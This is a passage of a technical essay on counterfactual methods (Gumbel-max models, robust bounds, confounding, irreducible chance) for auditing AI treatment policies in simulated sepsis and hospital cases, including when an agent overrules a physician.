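### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag proposed a rule, called counterfactual stability, to exclude implausible answers. If the patient went to state i, the replay may end in a different state j only if the change of action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. In the example, the alternative action leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and lowers that of state 3, so the patient could not have gone to state 3. State 4 remains possible because its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

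Their Gumbel-max model obeys this rule. It gives each possible next state j a score,

log P(j | s, x) + g_j

where g_j is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. To replay a transition, a computer draws many sets of noise and keeps those for which the recorded state wins. It then puts in the probabilities for the alternative action and checks which state wins now. A formula in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) makes it possible to do this example by hand. The patient would have stayed in state 2 with probability 0.77 and gone to state 4 with probability 0.23.

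Oberst and Sontag intended the method to find cases that experts should review. They built a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with four vital signs and three treatments. One simulated patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose levels fluctuate. They recorded 1,000 patients under a nearly optimal policy, hid glucose and diabetes, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy scored better under standard evaluation methods, although it was worse. The replays were just as optimistic, and implied that about 10 per cent of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. Examining one of these patients revealed the mistake, because the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The replay was wrong about that patient, but it was useful because a reviewer could check it against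 information outside the model.

The main objection to the Gumbel-max model is that choosing it is arbitrary. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that obeys their stability rule for any set of probabilities, and left open whether one exists. Haugh and Singal showed that others exist. In the four-state example, the stability rule alone allows any probability from 0 to 1 for state 4. Lorberbom and colleagues choose among models by how precise an estimate they give. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it isn't evidence about a patient. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) defends the Gumbel-max model as simple, widely used, and the natural choice under a classic theory of how decisions are made, but that theory gives little reason to expect a disease to follow the model.

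The stability rule can also permit answers that experts would reject. In an example from Haugh and Singal, untreated patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and treated patients with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose doctors know the treatment never makes anyone worse. For an untreated patient whose outcome was "better", stability still allows "bad" under treatment, and a hand calculation with the Gumbel-max model gives it a probability of 6 per cent.

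Checking the model's average predictions does not help in auditing a single patient's episode. Oberst and Sontag prove that the replayed rewards, averaged over all recorded episodes, equal the new policy's ordinary expected reward under every structural model that matches the true transition probabilities. These models differ only in how they divide the total reward among patients.

### Ranges instead of a single answer

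Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model can give. In principle, this means considering every way of assigning a next state to each pair of state and action. With two states and two actions there are 16 ways, but with ten states and four actions there are 10^40. Lally and colleagues proved that the search reduces to short formulas. Let p be the probability of the recorded next state under the recorded action, and q the probability of the next state in question under the alternative. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

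max{0, (q + p − 1) / p} and min{1, q / p}

The range is narrow when p is close to 1. But audits usually concern rare failures, for which p is small, so the range is often too wide to be useful. For the family's question, p is 0.15 and q is 0.25, so the range runs from 0 to 1.

To narrow the ranges, Lally and colleagues assume stability and add their own rule, counterfactual monotonicity. The rule compares a state's probability in the replay with its ordinary probability under the alternative action. The state that occurred must be at least as likely in the replay, and a state that could have occurred but did not must be no more likely. The Gumbel-max model can break this rule, and in one of their examples it raises the probability of a state that could have occurred but did not from 0.60 to 0.65.

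These are the answers for the four-state example, mostly calculated by hand:

| Next state | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Gumbel-max | Range without assumptions | Range with both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

Lally and colleagues then look for the policy with the best worst-case result in the replayed episode. They compared it with the policy that is best under the Gumbel-max model, using 100 recorded episodes in each of five simulated problems:

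| Problem | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy | Average width of the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, reliable moves | 346 | 304 | 0.08 |
| Grid world, unreliable moves | −81 | −230 | 0.55 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 | 0.14 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 | 0.18 |

The robust policy was bound to score best in this comparison, because it maximises the quantity that the table reports. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows that in the sepsis problem, a policy that looks best under the Gumbel-max model can do far worse if another model is true. But caution can also lower average performance. For one sepsis episode that ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better than the robust policy on average over the models that the researchers sampled.

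The two rules narrowed the ranges only slightly. In the grid world with unreliable moves, the average width would be 0.65 without them.

These ranges assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), an October 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, also allows for estimation error. In one grid world, where the value of the alternative policy was 333, the average range was 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded episodes and 241 to 389 with a million. If the probabilities were known exactly, it would still be 249 to 387, so most of the uncertainty remaining after a million episodes comes from not knowing the causal model.

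The follow-up also looks for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected result above a chosen threshold under every compatible model. In one grid-world episode that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, but reaching the goal required changing two. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, so an auditor relying on it might blame a single decision when changing that decision alone would not reliably have been enough.

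### Hidden factors and plain chance

Both sets of bounds assume no hidden confounders, and in the simulated hospital the rules can fail badly when there are some. Suppose the auditor's records contain only the corticosteroid level and not the physician's intention. When the level is low, 55 per cent of patients are healthy with the drug and 55 per cent without it. Since the probabilities are the same under both treatments, stability implies that a patient who did badly with the drug would certainly have done badly without it. But the drug mostly fails patients whose mood and wealth make withholding it the better choice. By hand calculation from the published table, at least two thirds of the patients who did badly with the drug would have been healthy without it.

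Another problem is that all these methods treat the world as deterministic once the hidden inputs are fixed. Judea Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid have long disagreed about this, as *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes. Pearl's approach adds hidden variables until every outcome has a complete cause. Dawid objects that these variables often correspond to nothing real, and considers counterfactuals meaningless in those cases. Beckers agrees with Dawid about the variables but still gives the counterfactuals a meaning. If a model includes every real cause and some chance is left over, that chance is independent for different actions, so what happened under one action is no evidence about the luck the patient would have had under another. In the four-state example, the answers would be the ordinary probabilities for the alternative action, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50,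 even though this breaks the stability rule.

*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) objects that Beckers' counterfactuals would mislead anyone who used them to choose policies. That is a reason not to use them for future decisions, but an audit is about an episode that is already over.

In August 2026, Lally, Kazemi and colleagues combined hidden factors with irreducible chance in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*. For example, in the family's case, given the physician's intention, the patient was equally likely to have been wealthy and in a good mood or poor and in a bad mood. The drug fails in 10 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, so its failure raises the probability that the patient belonged to the second group to two thirds. Without the drug, patients in the two groups are healthy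 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. If all the remaining chance is irreducible, deferring would have worked with probability (0.2 + 2 × 0.3) / 3, or about 0.27.

The August paper deals with a hidden factor that stays the same throughout an episode. Its method limits how far that factor can shift the odds of each next state, much like the sensitivity models for average policy value. It then looks for the policy that performs best in the worst case. The researchers calibrate the limit on the recorded vital signs.

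They tested the method on the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden. The recorded policy acted optimally half of the time and at random otherwise, and rewards ranged from −10 for death to 10 for discharge. The table shows the improvement over the recorded return, for ten suboptimal episodes of each kind:

| Patients | Improvement the method predicted | Improvement when diabetes is known |
|---|---|---|
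| Diabetic | 3.4 ± 10.9 | 7.4 ± 10.7 |
| Not diabetic | −0.5 ± 9.1 | 5.0 ± 7.4 |

We can conclude very little from these results. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average improvement runs from about −0.3 to 15.1 for diabetic patients and from −0.3 to 10.3 for the others, so both include zero. If they are standard errors, the intervals are much wider. The spreads also suggest that the new policy would have made some episodes worse. A policy that acts at random half the time is easy to beat, particularly in episodes chosen because they went badly. The test uses the same assumption about chance as the method, so it cannot show whether that assumption holds for real patients.

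The formula for replaying a transition can also change the result when the patient's state and treatment stay the same. The paper explains that the result should then be the same whether or not the patient has diabetes, but the formula guarantees this only to the extent that the auditor is sure about the diabetes. If there is an 80 per cent probability that the patient is not diabetic, the recorded next state gets a guaranteed weight of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and the rest goes to a fresh draw, so a patient who died could survive in the replay.

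Lally and colleagues leave memoryless confounders, the kind in an MDPUC, to future work.

### What an auditor may claim

For a single decision with a healthy or unhealthy outcome, an auditor needs only the two success rates for patients with the same state and intention. The formula for the range then gives these answers for cases in which the agent overruled the physician and the patient did badly:

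| Hospital | Physician intended to | Agent's action | Chance that deferring would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, low level | withhold the drug | gave it | 0 to 1 |
| Simulated, high level | withhold the drug | gave it | 0 to 0.6 |
| North | give the drug | withheld it | 0.6 to 1 |
| North | withhold the drug | gave it | 0.33 to 1 |
| South | withhold the drug | gave it | 0 to 1 |

When the agent at North withheld a drug that the physician wanted to give, the auditor can conclude that deferring would probably have produced a healthy score, because this is true under every compatible model. In the other four cases, the auditor cannot conclude whether deferring would probably have worked.

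The Gumbel-max model would give a single number in each row, always the lowest in the range. This is because, with two possible outcomes, stability makes the replayed outcome differ from the recorded one as rarely as the probabilities allow. Its numbers therefore imply the least possible blame for bad results and the least possible credit for good ones. An auditor who reports these numbers should also state the assumption behind them and give the range, especially if the auditor works for the company that built the agent.

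Claims about many cases can be much stronger than claims about one. Suppose the agent overruled the simulated physician at 100 visits where the level was low and she intended to withhold the drug. About 85 of the patients would be healthy, against about 25 if it had deferred. The auditor can conclude that overruling her left about 60 more patients healthy. Doing so may have helped 60 to 75 patients and harmed 0 to 15, but the auditor cannot tell which ones.

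One patient's outcome also does not show whether the decision was right. At North, withholding a drug that the physician wants to give is a mistake even if the patient recovers, because it lowers the success rate from 0.80 to 0.50. At the simulated hospital, overruling the physician was right even for the family's patient. An auditor can judge the decision by the forward-looking figures without knowing what would have happened to that patient otherwise.

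In a longer episode, the auditor must also specify what else would have changed. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, replay a simulated sepsis case in which a clinician accepted an AI system's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. About 46 per cent of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the override's direct effect on the patient's condition. By this calculation, the clinician would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame if nobody could expect them to predict the AI's later responses. These figures depend on an assumption that picks out one causal model, and Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions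 often fail in practice.

None of this is possible if the hospital recorded only the treatment that the agent chose. Without a record of what the physician intended before the agent acted, the auditor does not know which treatment the patient would have received if the agent had deferred. Asking the physician afterwards is a poor substitute, since by then she knows how the patient did.
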